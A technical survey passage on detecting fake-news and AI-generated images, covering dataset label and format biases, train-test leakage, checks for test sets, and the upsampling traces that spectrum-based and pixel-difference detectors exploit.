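The largest loss, 5.2 points, came when the network used only the image. Models that also used text lost between 1.8 and 3.5 points, as expected if the text is already enough to classify many of the posts that the frequency input would otherwise help with.

A loss of this kind measures how much a finished model depends on one part, but does not show that a different model needs it. *MVIR* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with no frequency input, built by some of the same researchers as the model with four discriminators. It uses VGG-19 and BERT, and it weighs the regions of an image in 12 different ways because several news texts may describe different aspects of the same picture. It reached 92.4% on Weibo and 89.5% on GossipCop, while the model with four discriminators reached 92.4% and 89.4%,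 excluding a version that also uses comments from a language model. The paper also lists MCAN, which uses DCT histograms, at 89.9% on Weibo. So a better treatment of pixels and text can make up for the missing frequency branch, at least on these two datasets.

### How much do Weibo images reveal?

The results in *FNR* (Ghorbanpour, Ramezani and colleagues, 2021) contradict the high accuracy that MVNN and MCAN obtained from images alone. On Weibo images without text, accuracy was 52% for a simple CNN, 60% for VGG-19, and 68% for a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image like words in a sentence. BERT reached 81% from the text alone. Ghorbanpour and colleagues call the Weibo images "not very expressive" and suggest that false posts there mostly reuse pictures from real news.

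The disagreement is large even for a single network. This is what three groups report for VGG-19 on images from Weibo:

| Researchers | Version of VGG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ghorbanpour and colleagues | Pre-trained on ImageNet | 60% |
| Qi and colleagues | Pre-trained on ImageNet | 72.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | Trained further on Weibo | 75.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | Trained further on Weibo | 85.7% |

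Further training explains part of the spread, but the two versions with further training still differ by ten points. The groups also selected and divided the posts differently. For example, Wu and colleagues kept 7,850 posts, while Qi and colleagues used 9,528.

Some of the low figures are questionable. For VGG-19, Ghorbanpour and colleagues report an accuracy of 60% but an AUC of 0.47, which is worse than guessing. The vision transformer's AUC of 0.72 fits its 68% accuracy much better, so that accuracy is the most credible of their three results.

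Their preparation of the data may matter even more. They deleted low-quality images and resized the rest to 224×224 pixels. If false posts tend to carry degraded, heavily compressed images, as Qi and colleagues believe, the deletion removed many of the images that would help identify those posts, and the resizing disturbed the compression traces in the others. The 68% therefore reflects the visible content of Weibo images more than the traces in their files.

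The images were weak predictors on their own but still improved results when combined with the text. A model using both reached 87% on Weibo, six points more than BERT alone, and 88% when Ghorbanpour and colleagues also trained it to compare the image with the text.

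## Datasets and what their labels teach

The images labelled fake in a training set may differ from those labelled real in who posted them, how large the files are or how often they have been saved. A network can use these differences to score well without learning anything about falsehood. An accuracy figure therefore means little until we know how researchers collected the images and what the labels record.

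### The Weibo posts

Most of the results in the previous section come from the Weibo set, which Jin and colleagues published in 2017. It has 4,749 fake and 4,779 real posts from May 2012 to January 2016, each with one image. Its makers removed duplicates and very small images.

The fake posts come from Weibo's official rumour-debunking service. Users report suspicious posts to it, and a committee of reputable users judges them, according to *Image Credibility Analysis with Effective Domain Transferred Deep Networks* (2016), which built an earlier set of 14,616 Weibo images in a similar way. Xinhua, China's state news agency, verified the real posts. In the earlier set, the real posts came from Xinhua's system for detecting hot news.

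"Fake" here means that someone reported a post and Weibo confirmed the report, while "real" probably means that a national news agency covered the event. The set is therefore unlikely to include a true post about a flooded street in a small town or a false post that nobody reported.

The true and false posts used to train MVNN come from different sources, which may explain the accuracy of its frequency branch. True posts about hot news may carry more fresh press photographs, while reported rumours come from ordinary users who pass on screenshots and saved copies. Qi and colleagues, who trained the network, instead attribute the accuracy to repeated uploading, which degrades the images in false posts. A network that had learned the difference between the sources would flag a true eyewitness picture that had gone through several phones. Keeping topics apart between training and test does not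 help, because each class comes from the same source in both sets.

Qi and colleagues did not test this explanation. A direct test would use true and false posts from the same kind of account, or resize and save every picture identically, and then measure how much accuracy remains. Two other results suggest the explanation may be right. Ghorbanpour and colleagues got low scores after deleting poor images and resizing the rest, and in *GraMuFeN* (Kananian, Badiei and Ghahramnai, 2023) a 152-layer CNN reached 71% on Weibo images alone, against 84.6% for MVNN. But the networks and the selection of posts also differed, so neither result is conclusive.

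The English dataset described in *Improving Fake News Detection by Using an Entity-enhanced Framework* (2021) effectively labels articles by publisher. Its 2,844 fake articles come from websites that people had rated as having low credibility, and its 2,825 real ones come from outlets such as the New York Times. A false story in a respected newspaper would therefore count as real, and a network could learn each site's usual image size and compression settings.

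### The Twitter posts

The other standard set comes from the MediaEval task described in *Verifying Multimedia Use at MediaEval 2016* (Boididou, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2016). The task defines a post as fake if its picture or video does not represent the event it refers to, and as real if it does. The researchers left out posts that only joked about a false picture or reported that it was false. They checked the pictures by hand against articles and blogs, then searched Twitter for posts with the same picture or a near copy.

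The 15,821 posts in the development data share only 413 images and videos, an average of about 38 posts for each.

| Event | Real images | Posts with them | Misused images | Posts with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Sandy | 148 | 4,664 | 62 | 5,559 |
| Boston Marathon bombing | 28 | 344 | 35 | 189 |
| Nepal earthquake | 11 | 1,004 | 21 | 356 |
| Solar eclipse | 4 | 140 | 6 | 137 |
| Garissa attack | 2 | 73 | 2 | 6 |
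| Flight MH370 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 501 |
| "Syrian Boy" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,786 |
| Ten other events | 0 | 0 | 64 | 1,062 |

Twelve of the 17 events have only fake posts. Some of these were hoaxes from the start, but MH370 was a real event, and the dataset search happened to find no real pictures of it. A network trained on this set could learn to treat aircraft wreckage as a sign of fake news. It would then correctly flag the 2009 crash photograph with the MH370 caption, but it would also flag a true report with a genuine picture of a wreck.

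The table shows how accurate a program can be if it knows only which event a post is about and always gives the more common label for that event. It is right for 66% of all posts, compared with 61% for a program that calls everything fake. Hurricane Sandy lowers this figure because its two labels are nearly balanced. On the other 16 events, the program is right 88% of the time.

One picture, listed as "Syrian Boy", accounts for 19% of the fake posts. A network that recognised only that picture and labelled everything else real would have a true positive rate of 19%.

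Other researchers have used slightly different versions of the Twitter dataset. *Multimodal Emergent Fake News Detection via Meta Neural Process Networks* (2021) counts 514 images across 12,617 posts. Qi and colleagues found fewer than 500 distinct images and decided that the set was too small to train MVNN. Kananian and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on the Twitter images alone. Their network correctly labeled 91% of the fake posts but only 44% of the real ones, so much of its accuracy came from calling most posts fake.

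The set also differs from the misinformation that fact-checkers usually see. It consists mainly of manipulated and digitally created images, according to *VERITE* (2023), whereas Dufour and colleagues found that misleading images were the most common type in fact checks.

### Shared events and repeated pictures

If researchers shuffle all posts and set aside a fifth for testing, most events end up in both the training and test sets. Of the 1,786 "Syrian Boy" posts, about 1,429 would be in the training set and 357 in the test set. They all have the same picture, so the network only has to memorize it to label the test posts correctly.

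Pictures that appear in both the training and test data can inflate a network's score. If 300 of 1,000 test posts carry pictures from the training data with the same label, a network that has memorized all 300 and classifies 60% of the others correctly gets 300 + 420 = 720 posts right. Its test accuracy is 72%, but the operator should expect 60% on new pictures.

Losses of this kind can be large in rumour detection. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) compares random splits with chronological ones, where the training and test posts come from different periods. The best model on one Twitter collection lost at least 39.4% of its accuracy with the chronological splits. The models classified test posts correctly only when these closely resembled training posts. The study covered rumour detectors in general, not image networks,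 but an image network can memorise a picture at least as easily as a text network can memorise a phrase.

MediaEval's own split puts different events in the training and test sets, but results still depend heavily on which events the test set contains. In *Improving Generalization for Multimodal Fake News Detection* (2023), Tahmasebi, Hakimov and colleagues trained a model that combines a CNN for images with BERT for text. Its F1 score was 0.87 on the 2015 test events and 0.63 on the 2016 test events, although it had more training data for 2016.

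Duplicates are a separate problem because they can remain within a single event and may be much more common in one class. *Mining Dual Emotion for Fake News Detection* (2019) examined Weibo-16, a set of Weibo posts and comments distinct from the image set above. Removing duplicates cut its fake posts from 2,312 to 1,355, while the real posts contained none. Training on the original version therefore uses repeated copies of some false stories but only one copy of each true story.

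Duplicates in the test set affect a score less predictably, because copies raise it if the network classifies the copied post correctly and lower it otherwise. Researchers trained two detectors on deduplicated data. When they also removed the duplicates from the test set, one detector's score rose and the other's fell.

Exact matching also misses some copies. Kananian and colleagues started with 12,237 posts from a version of the Twitter set that others had already cleaned, and had 11,817 left after they ignored retweet marks and the names of mentioned users when comparing posts. Image matching must allow for small differences too, because a platform's recompression changes nearly every byte of a file. Copies in the earlier Weibo set were found with locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar images the same short code.

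### Sets that pair pictures with captions

Since 2020, researchers have published larger and more recent datasets of posts with pictures. *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* (Shen, Oin and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of several.

| Set | Language | Period of posts | Real | Fake | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakeddit | English | 2008–2019 | 527,049 | 628,501 | 682,996 |
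| GossipCop | English | up to 2020 | 16,817 | 5,323 | 18,417 |
| Weibo21 | Chinese | 2014–2021 | 4,640 | 4,488 | 9,128 |
| CFND | Chinese | up to 2024 | 16,394 | 10,271 | 26,665 |
| AMG | English | 2016–2024 | 3,018 | 2,004 | 5,022 |
| Weibo26 | Chinese | 2024–2026 | 9,473 | 5,681 | 15,154 |

The real and fake labels in these sets apply to the post, so a network cannot learn to find edits from them. For that task, MediaEval 2016 also offered a development set of 33 tampered and 33 untampered images, far too few to train a CNN.

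How good a score is also depends on the class sizes. About 76% of GossipCop's posts are real, so the 89% that the best models in the previous section reached there is only about 13 points better than always answering "real". Weibo's posts are evenly divided between real and fake, so 92% there is a gain of about 42 points.

A caption alone can also reveal the label. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025) gives the example of a claim that Adolf Hitler has come back to life, which anyone can reject without the picture. In COSMOS, a dataset of real-world image-caption pairs, models that used only the text could outperform models that used both text and images. A high score on such a dataset is not evidence that a network has used the picture.

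Tahmasebi and colleagues tested whether models compare the picture with the text. They made four altered copies of each of 100 real MediaEval posts, for 500 posts in total. One of their models uses CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. They trained one version of their model on MediaEval alone and others with 258,488 genuine news pictures and captions from the VisualNews collection, plus false pairs made by swapping pictures or names. The table shows how many of each 100 posts the MediaEval-only version got right, and how many a combination of the other versions got right by majority vote.

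| Version of the 100 posts | Correct label | MediaEval alone | With added news pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All real | 73 | 94 |
| Picture from a different event | All fake | 40 | 100 |
| Similar picture of the same event | All real | 69 | 97 |
| Event in the text replaced | All fake | 51 | 62 |
| Event removed from the text | 94 real, 6 fake | 41 | 63 |

The model trained on MediaEval alone was 93% accurate on the ordinary test set but only about 54% accurate on the 500 posts. None of the other four models trained only on MediaEval did better than 59% on those posts, which is the accuracy a program would get by calling every post real.

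The added news pairs raised accuracy on the 500 posts to 83% but lowered it on the ordinary MediaEval test from 93% to 70%. One reason may be that the original 93% depended partly on features peculiar to the MediaEval data. Another may be that swapped pictures don't fully resemble hoaxes. Someone who doctors a photograph of sharks in a flooded street writes a caption that fits it, and a network that has learned to detect mismatches between picture and caption would classify the post as real.

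Weibo26, which Shen and colleagues built, is the newest of the sets in the table and labels each post twice, once for whether it is true and once for whether it contains generated content. It has 5,583 posts without generated content and 9,571 with it. The researchers made the second group from existing news in four ways:

- a language model writes an accurate text for a picture from real news
- a language model writes a false text for a picture from real news
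- an image generator illustrates a true text
- an image generator illustrates a false text

The images in the generated posts come from six image generators, and the dataset includes a generated post only if all three reviewers approved it. The dataset leaves out the source posts, so a generated post and its original never appear together.

This design provides a check on networks that use only the image. In the first two groups, both true and false posts carry pictures from real news, so such a network should distinguish them no better than chance. If it does better, it is using some flaw in how the dataset was built. In the other two groups, the same generators made the pictures for true and false posts, so detecting the generator does not help either.

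The generated posts in Weibo26 never circulated, so their images lack the degradation that platforms cause. These images presumably left the generator as clean files, while the others came from social media and news sites. Unless the researchers saved all the images in the same way, a network trained on Weibo26 could learn to identify the generated ones by the condition of the file.

### File format as a giveaway

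This weakness affected much of the earlier research on synthetic images. The best-documented case is GenImage, a benchmark with nearly equal numbers of real and generated images. The real images come from ImageNet, and the generated ones show the same classes of object and come from eight generators, seven diffusion models and one GAN. Researchers usually train a detector on images from one generator and test it on images from all eight.

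Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fake or JPEG?* that GenImage stores its real images as JPEG files, mostly at quality 96, and its generated images as lossless PNG files. Five of the six datasets they examined had this mismatch. The sixth stored all its images as PNG, but most of the real ones had previously been JPEGs.

Converting a JPEG to PNG preserves the decoded pixels exactly, including any traces of JPEG compression. A network can therefore learn to recognize the original format from the pixels even when all files have the same extension.

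Grommelt and colleagues first compressed the generated test images. ResNet50's accuracy dropped sharply even at quality 95, because it now labelled many of these images real. This result alone is ambiguous, since compression might have destroyed the generator's traces. They therefore also compressed real photographs of faces, which contain no such traces and were available as PNG files.

| Real photographs saved as | Share labelled real |
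|---|---|
| PNG | 80.5% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

The pictures were no more real than before, so the network must have learned to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph. It would therefore tend to classify a synthetic image in a news post as real if the platform had compressed it.

Image size can also reveal whether an image is generated. Each GenImage generator produces squares of one size, from 128 to 1,024 pixels wide, while the real photographs vary and are often around 450 pixels wide. ResNet50 resizes every input to 224×224 pixels, which cuts the width of a 450-pixel photograph by half but that of a 256-pixel generated image by only an eighth, leaving different resampling traces. Networks trained on images from a particular generator made the most mistakes on real photographs of about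 the size that generator produces.

Grommelt and colleagues trained only on real images saved at quality 96 and generated images that they saved once at the same quality. This removed the compression difference as a false cue, and accuracy on images compressed at quality 95 rose from 53.9% to 67.2%, averaged over all combinations of training and test generators. At quality 60, accuracy rose only from 50.6% to 55.1%, still close to guessing, so the detector was not robust to strong compression.

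They also matched image sizes for the three generators that produce 512-pixel images. The training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000, yet average accuracy over the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a transformer. Accuracy fell by about seven points when they trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on Wukong, which produces images of the same size. The shared size had probably inflated the earlier score.

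Even when both classes are saved as JPEG, different compression settings can reveal the label. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test set of real faces and GAN faces in which every real image had one quantisation table and every generated image had another. A program could separate the classes by reading only the file headers.

Chameleon, a collection of 14,863 real and 11,170 generated images from the web, has an even simpler flaw, although it was meant to be a harder and more realistic test than its predecessors. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) reports that every real image is exactly 500 pixels wide and that only one generated image is. A classifier could therefore label all but one of the 26,033 images correctly from width alone.

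### When compression seems to help

A format mismatch can also make a detector look robust. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) examined detectors that need no labelled examples. They tested them on 800 real and 700 generated images from GenImage. One detector passes each image through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, and measures how much the image changes. Generated images should change less than photographs.

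This detector's AUC rose as Zhou and Wang compressed the images more strongly, which makes little sense, since compression destroys information. They then saved every image at quality 95 before the test, so that real and generated files were last saved at the same quality.

| Preparation | No further compression | Quality 70 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files as GenImage stores them | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
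| All files first saved at quality 95 | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.760 |

The rise shrank from 0.022 to 0.011, so the format explains about half of the apparent improvement. Almost all of the rest came from BigGAN, the only GAN in the benchmark, whose AUC went from 0.879 to 0.979. BigGAN's images are only 128 pixels wide, and the detector enlarged them to 512 before scoring, which seems to interact oddly with compression.

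The detector uses a second network to measure how much an image has changed. With a different network for this step, compression lowered AUC as usual, from 0.825 to 0.776 on the original files and from 0.835 to 0.775 on the re-saved ones. Re-saving changed the AUC on uncompressed images by no more than about 0.01 for any detector in the audit. A benchmark can thus be a fair test of a detector's accuracy on uncompressed images but still give a misleading measure of its robustness.

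Re-saving every image with the same JPEG settings only equalises the last compression. The photographs can still carry a double-compression pattern, which generated images lack if they had never been compressed before. Most of GenImage's real images started at JPEG quality 96, where the quantisation steps are small, so the remaining trace is weak in that dataset. It would be strong in a dataset of heavily compressed pictures from social media.

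### Checks for a test set

The following checks would have caught the faults described above. Most of them take a few lines of code.

1. **Events and pictures must not cross the split.** Researchers should group posts by event, put each group wholly on one side, and then search for near copies across the two sides. Splitting by date is not enough. *T³SVFND* (2025), a study of fake-news videos, found lower scores when it separated events than when it separated periods, possibly because old false stories keep coming back.

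2. **Trivial cues must fail.** Image width, file size, the quantisation table and the publisher's name should each predict the label no better than chance. If the test is supposed to measure the use of pictures, a model that sees only the caption should also do poorly.

3. **Both classes need the same saving history.** *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) sends every image through one saving routine with identical quantisation tables. It is better still to start from photographs that were never compressed, as Synthbuster does. That set pairs uncompressed photographs with images from nine generators. Researchers can also retrain on matched files, as in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026), where a detector trained only on PNG files kept its high scores on PNG and JPEG versions of the test images. This rules out the format only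 if the real PNG files had never been JPEGs.

4. **Sizes must match, and the method of matching must be reported.** Pandey compared a detector trained only on real photographs and altered copies of them with one trained on 162,000 generated images. On Synthbuster, the first caught 4.4 percentage points more fakes when he shrank the real photographs to the size of the generated ones, and 9.7 points fewer when he cropped them instead. Neither method is neutral, so a ranking that holds under only one of them is not reliable.

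5. **The subjects must match.** If the generated images show politicians and the real ones show landscapes, the network can learn the subject. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) therefore also tests on sets where the generated images follow automatic descriptions of the real ones.

6. **Results must be separate for each class.** *BIAS-ID* (2026) measures how far compression moves a detector's average score for real images and for generated ones. A shift of both towards "real" means that the answer depends partly on the compression level. The absence of a shift is not a sign of quality, since UnivFD, one of the detectors tested, was unbiased but still ineffective.

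7. **Some pictures must appear with both a true and a false caption.** A network that sees only the image should score exactly 50% on these pairs. A higher figure means that the two copies of the picture differ in some way, such as their compression, and the test set needs repair.

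## Traces that image generators leave

Synthetic images can differ from photographs in format, size and subject, and a network can score well by using those differences alone. But detection still worked after Grommelt and colleagues matched formats and sizes, so the pictures themselves must also differ. The best-studied cause is upsampling, in which a generator enlarges its small internal grid to full size. Each upsampling step can leave a fine, regular pattern that photographs usually lack.

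### Stretching a row of numbers

Suppose a generator must double the length of the row 1, 2, 3, 4. One method inserts a zero after each number, which gives 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4, 0, and a later filter fills in the gaps.

The Fourier transform shows what this does to the waves in the row. For N numbers x(0) to x(N − 1), the value for the wave that repeats k times across the row is

X(k) = Σₙ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N)

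Each value is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of the wave, and its angle gives the position of the crests. For the short row and k = 1, the multipliers are 1, −i, −1 and i, so X(1) = 1 − 2i − 3 + 4i = −2 + 2i. The four values are

10, −2 + 2i, −2, −2 − 2i

and the eight values of the stretched row are

10, −2 + 2i, −2, −2 − 2i, 10, −2 + 2i, −2, −2 − 2i.

When a row of four values is stretched to eight by inserting a zero after each value, the original spectrum appears twice. The waves that repeat k and k + 4 times across the stretched row have the same values at every second position, where the original values are. The stretched row is zero at the positions in between, so multiplying it by either wave and adding the products gives the same sum. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019) prove this for a row of any length in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*.

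In a row of eight numbers, k = 4 is the finest possible wave, alternating from one number to the next. Its strength here is 10, the same as the flat pattern's at k = 0. The repeat has produced a strong alternating pattern from the row's average.

Many generators copy each number instead, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4. This is the same as inserting zeros and then sliding a filter with the weights 1, 1 along the row. The filter multiplies the strength of wave k by 2·|cos(πk/8)|, which is 2 for the flat pattern (k = 0), 0.77 at k = 3 and 0 at k = 4. A third method inserts the average of the two neighbours. The table shows the strength of each wave, and positions 5 to 7 mirror positions 3 to 1.

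| Stretched row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros: 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4, 0 | 10 | 2.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 10 |
| Copies: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 20 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Averages: 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 2.5 | 20 | 4.8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |

(The last average is 2.5 because the transform treats the row as a loop, so 1 follows 4.)

The short row could not hold any wave finer than the one now at position 2, so positions 3 and 4 would be empty if stretching added nothing. Copying and averaging weaken the repeat without removing it. Both leave position 4 empty, but the strength at position 3 is still 11% of the flat pattern's with copies and 4% with averages, compared with 28% with zeros.

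A generator then applies learned filters. Inserting zeros and then applying such a filter is called transposed convolution, the usual upsampling step in early GANs. The filter could suppress the repeat, but training doesn't require it to. Zhang and colleagues also point out that suppressing too much blurs the picture.

### What the trace looks like in a picture's spectrum

Generators usually enlarge their data in several steps. Inserting zeros twice turns four numbers into sixteen and repeats the spectrum four times, starting at positions 0, 4, 8 and 12. Researchers usually draw a picture's spectrum with the coarsest waves in the centre, which puts the copies at one quarter and three quarters of the width and at the edge. Zhang and colleagues examined a face made by a generator with two such steps and found bright blobs at those quarter points, across and down, in its spectrum. A blob there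 corresponds to a pattern that repeats every four pixels, and the face showed a faint checkerboard when magnified.

In photographs, fine waves are much weaker than coarse ones. A wave's power, its strength squared, falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so a wave twice as fine has about a quarter of the power. Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, averaged the DCT spectra of 10,000 photographs of faces and found this smooth decline. They applied the DCT to each whole image, not to blocks of 8×8 pixels. The average for 10,000 faces from StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic portraits, contained a grid and had too much strength in the finest waves. Grids were also common in the spectra of GANs trained on photographs of dogs. Averaging matters because the scene in a single picture can hide a weak pattern.

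In *Watch your Up-Convolution*, Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) reduced the spectrum to one curve by adding up the power in each ring around the centre. To isolate the effect of upsampling, they built a small network that restores shrunken photographs to their original size. With transposed convolution, the output had far too much power at high frequencies. With copying or averaging pixels, it had too little, and the pictures looked blurred. Upsampling can therefore produce too much or too little high-frequency power, and a detector that looks only for an excess will miss some generators.

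Durall and colleagues also tried to remove the error during training by penalising the network for a wrong curve. One layer with 3×3 filters could not correct it however heavy the penalty, but three layers with 5×5 filters greatly reduced it.

### CNNs on spectra

Zhang and colleagues built one of the early CNNs that take a spectrum as input. They computed the Fourier transform of each colour channel, kept the logarithm of each wave's strength and discarded its position. The classifier was ResNet34, a 34-layer CNN already trained on ordinary photographs. They trained it further on images from CycleGAN, which converts pictures from one category to another, such as horses into zebras.

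AutoGAN is a simulator for cases where nobody has access to the generator behind a fake. It passes real pictures through a network built like a GAN's generator and trains that network to return the same pictures. The copies look like the originals but carry upsampling traces, and a detector learns to tell the two apart.

Each detector in the table learned from one category of picture. The figures are its average accuracy over 14 categories of CycleGAN pictures.

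| Training images | Pixels as input | Spectrum as input |
|---|---|---|
| Horses, real and from CycleGAN | 81.2% | 92.9% |
| Horses, real and from AutoGAN | 65.3% | 94.0% |
| Japanese prints, real and from CycleGAN | 55.9% | 93.8% |
| Apples, real and from CycleGAN | 63.7% | 57.1% |

The spectrum usually helps because it depends less on what the picture shows. The apple images are an exception. According to Zhang and colleagues, the real apple photographs had been heavily compressed and contained little fine detail, so the network probably learned to treat missing detail as a sign of a real picture. Other datasets have similar problems.

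Detection accuracy also depended on the type of upsampling. A detector trained on images made with transposed convolution was 93.1% accurate on such images, but only 54.0% accurate after Zhang and colleagues changed CycleGAN's upsampling to copying neighbouring values. A detector trained on both kinds was 93.4% accurate on the first and 96.5% on the second. The CycleGAN detector also classified images from StarGAN, which has a similar structure, without error. It was only 50.3% accurate on images from GauGAN, whose generator copies neighbouring values in five steps.

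Frank and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers and about 170,000 weights on whole-image DCT spectra. A CNN suits these spectra better than raw JPEG coefficients because neighbouring values in a whole-image transform represent waves of nearly the same frequency. A generator's trace therefore appears as a bright dot or line on a smooth background, which a small filter can detect.

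The network classified pictures as real or as coming from one of four GANs, after training on 100,000 images from each source. On pictures of bedrooms, it was 99.6% accurate with spectra and 99.0% accurate with pixels. With a fifth of the training data, its accuracy was still 99.1% with spectra but fell to 85.8% with pixels. Converting images to spectra helps mainly because the network doesn't have to learn how to extract the traces from pixels.

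Detecting generated images does not always require a CNN. Frank and colleagues used a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs, to separate StyleGAN faces from photographs. It was 100% accurate on DCT values and 75.8% accurate on pixels. Durall and colleagues also reached 100% on 1,000 high-resolution faces by applying a support vector machine, which is simpler than a CNN, to their one-dimensional curve. Both 100% results came from tests on images from the same generators used in training.

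### Pixels from a single GAN

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, tested whether a detector could recognise images from generators it had never seen. They trained ResNet50 on pixels rather than frequency data. All the fake training images came from ProGAN, an earlier GAN from the makers of StyleGAN, with a separate model for each of 20 categories of scene or object. Each category had 36,000 training images, half of them real, for a total of 720,000. They also blurred half of the images and compressed half as JPEGs, at random strengths, to make the network less dependent on fragile detail.

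The network's score is its average precision, a ranking measure that, like the AUC, needs no threshold. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

| Test images from | Trained without blur or JPEG | Trained with both |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 100% | 100% |
| StyleGAN | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| BigGAN | 72.2% | 88.2% |
| CycleGAN | 84.0% | 96.8% |
| GauGAN | 67.0% | 98.1% |
| SAN, which enlarges photographs | 93.6% | 63.9% |
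| Face swaps | 98.2% | 66.3% |

The test images had not been blurred or compressed, so the improvement on the GANs did not come from training on the same kind of damage. Training on more categories also helped. The average over 11 generators was 81.3% when the ProGAN training images came from two categories and 91.4% when they came from 16. A version trained with less frequent blur and compression scored 99.1% on images from StyleGAN2, which appeared after Wang and colleagues had first written up their work.

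This evidence is of limited use for images from SAN, which sharpens and enlarges real photographs. Its output is technically synthetic but depicts a real scene. It differs from the original only in fine detail, which training with blur teaches the network to ignore. A more sensitive detector would catch SAN's images, but it might also flag a genuine picture in a news post just because someone had enlarged it.

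What the network learned is uncertain. Wang and colleagues averaged the spectra of images from each generator and found dots or lines for most generators, but few for ProGAN and BigGAN. The network still ranked ProGAN images perfectly, even after blur and compression, so it cannot have relied on strong periodic dots alone. Its rankings were also mostly unrelated to visible quality, with only a weak link for BigGAN and StarGAN. The traces seem specific to generated images, because the network did no better than chance on faces reshaped with Photoshop's liquify tool.

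### Neighbouring-pixel relationships

Upsampling can also be detected without computing a spectrum. *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines its effect on neighboring pixels. If a generator doubles a grid by copying, each number fills a 2×2 cell. The last filters then change these values, but in the same way at every position.

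A row with three pairs of equal pixels, a, a, b, b, c, c, shows why a relationship between pixels survives filtering. If the last filter has the weights ¼, ½, ¼, the middle pair becomes ¼a + ¾b and ¾b + ¼c, and its two pixels differ by (c − a)/4. With a = 10, b = 20 and c = 40, the pixels are 17.5 and 25, which differ by 7.5. In a photograph, grain changes each pixel separately, so the neighbouring pairs do not determine this difference. Real generators combine many grids and add non-linear steps, which makes the relationship looser.

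Tan and colleagues divide the picture into cells of 2×2 pixels with the values w₁ to w₄ and replace each cell with

0, w₂ − w₁, w₃ − w₁, w₄ − w₁.

Subtracting the first value in a cell from each of its values turns 104, 106, 103 and 107 into 0, 2, −1 and 3. This removes most of the scene, as do the high-pass filters that networks use to find edits. A small CNN with ResNet blocks and 1.44 million weights classifies the picture from these differences.

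The detector was trained on 144,000 images, half of them photographs and half ProGAN pictures of cars, cats, chairs and horses. It was tested on 38 sets of images from 28 generators and compared with earlier detectors trained on the same four ProGAN categories. The table gives average accuracy.

| Detector | Input | Seven GANs and face swaps | Nine more GANs | Eight diffusion models | Diffusion models, harder set | All 38 sets |
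|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Pixels | 67.1% | 62.3% | 51.0% | 49.9% | 57.3% |
| Frank and colleagues | DCT spectrum | 78.9% | 47.5% | 46.0% | 58.8% | 56.8% |
| Durall and colleagues | Spectrum as one curve | 67.7% | 60.3% | 47.0% | 51.2% | 56.6% |
| Tan and colleagues | Differences in 2×2 cells | 92.5% | 93.2% | 95.3% | 80.1% | 92.2% |

The fixed threshold partly explains the pixel network's low accuracy. In the first column, its average precision was 86.9% although its accuracy was 67.1%, so it often ranked the images correctly but mislabelled too many at that threshold. The two spectrum detectors did worse. Across the nine further GANs, the DCT detector's average precision was 54.7%, so a different threshold would hardly have helped.

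Tan and colleagues also tested other versions of the design. Subtracting a different pixel of the cell gave 87.5% to 91.4% on the first group of images, and using 3×3 cells gave 87.1% to 90.5%. They suggest that 2×2 cells work best because most generators double the grid at each step. They compared the versions on the same test images as the main result, which may make the chosen version look slightly better than it is.

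JPEG compression also changes these differences, so the scores are evidence of upsampling traces only if the real and generated test images had been through the same saving steps.

### From GANs to diffusion models

Diffusion models enlarge grids too. Tan and colleagues describe two designs. In the first, a network estimates the noise in the full-size picture by shrinking the picture internally and enlarging it again, and the program then removes that noise. In the second, called latent diffusion, the same process runs on a small grid, and a separate decoder turns the finished grid into a picture. The first versions of Stable Diffusion decode a 64×64 grid into 512×512 pixels by doubling its width and height three times.

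Upsampling layers produce the final image in latent diffusion models, as they do in GANs. In diffusion models that work on full-size images, upsampling affects the image only through the noise estimate. One would therefore expect clearer traces in latent diffusion images, and the results loosely fit this. The pixel-difference detector was 100% accurate on images from one latent diffusion model and 88.6% accurate on images from ADM, a full-size model. But it was also 99.8% accurate on images from DDPM, another full-size model.

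Detection accuracy can depend as much on the test set as on the generator. In the harder set, where Tan and colleagues sampled the images themselves with 1,000 denoising steps, accuracy on DDPM was 88.5%. They think accuracy is inflated on the easier sets because one consists largely of bedrooms and another of images made in 100 or 200 steps, which can look unclear. The harder set also included images from the commercial services Midjourney and DALL-E, on which accuracy was 77.4% and 80.7%.

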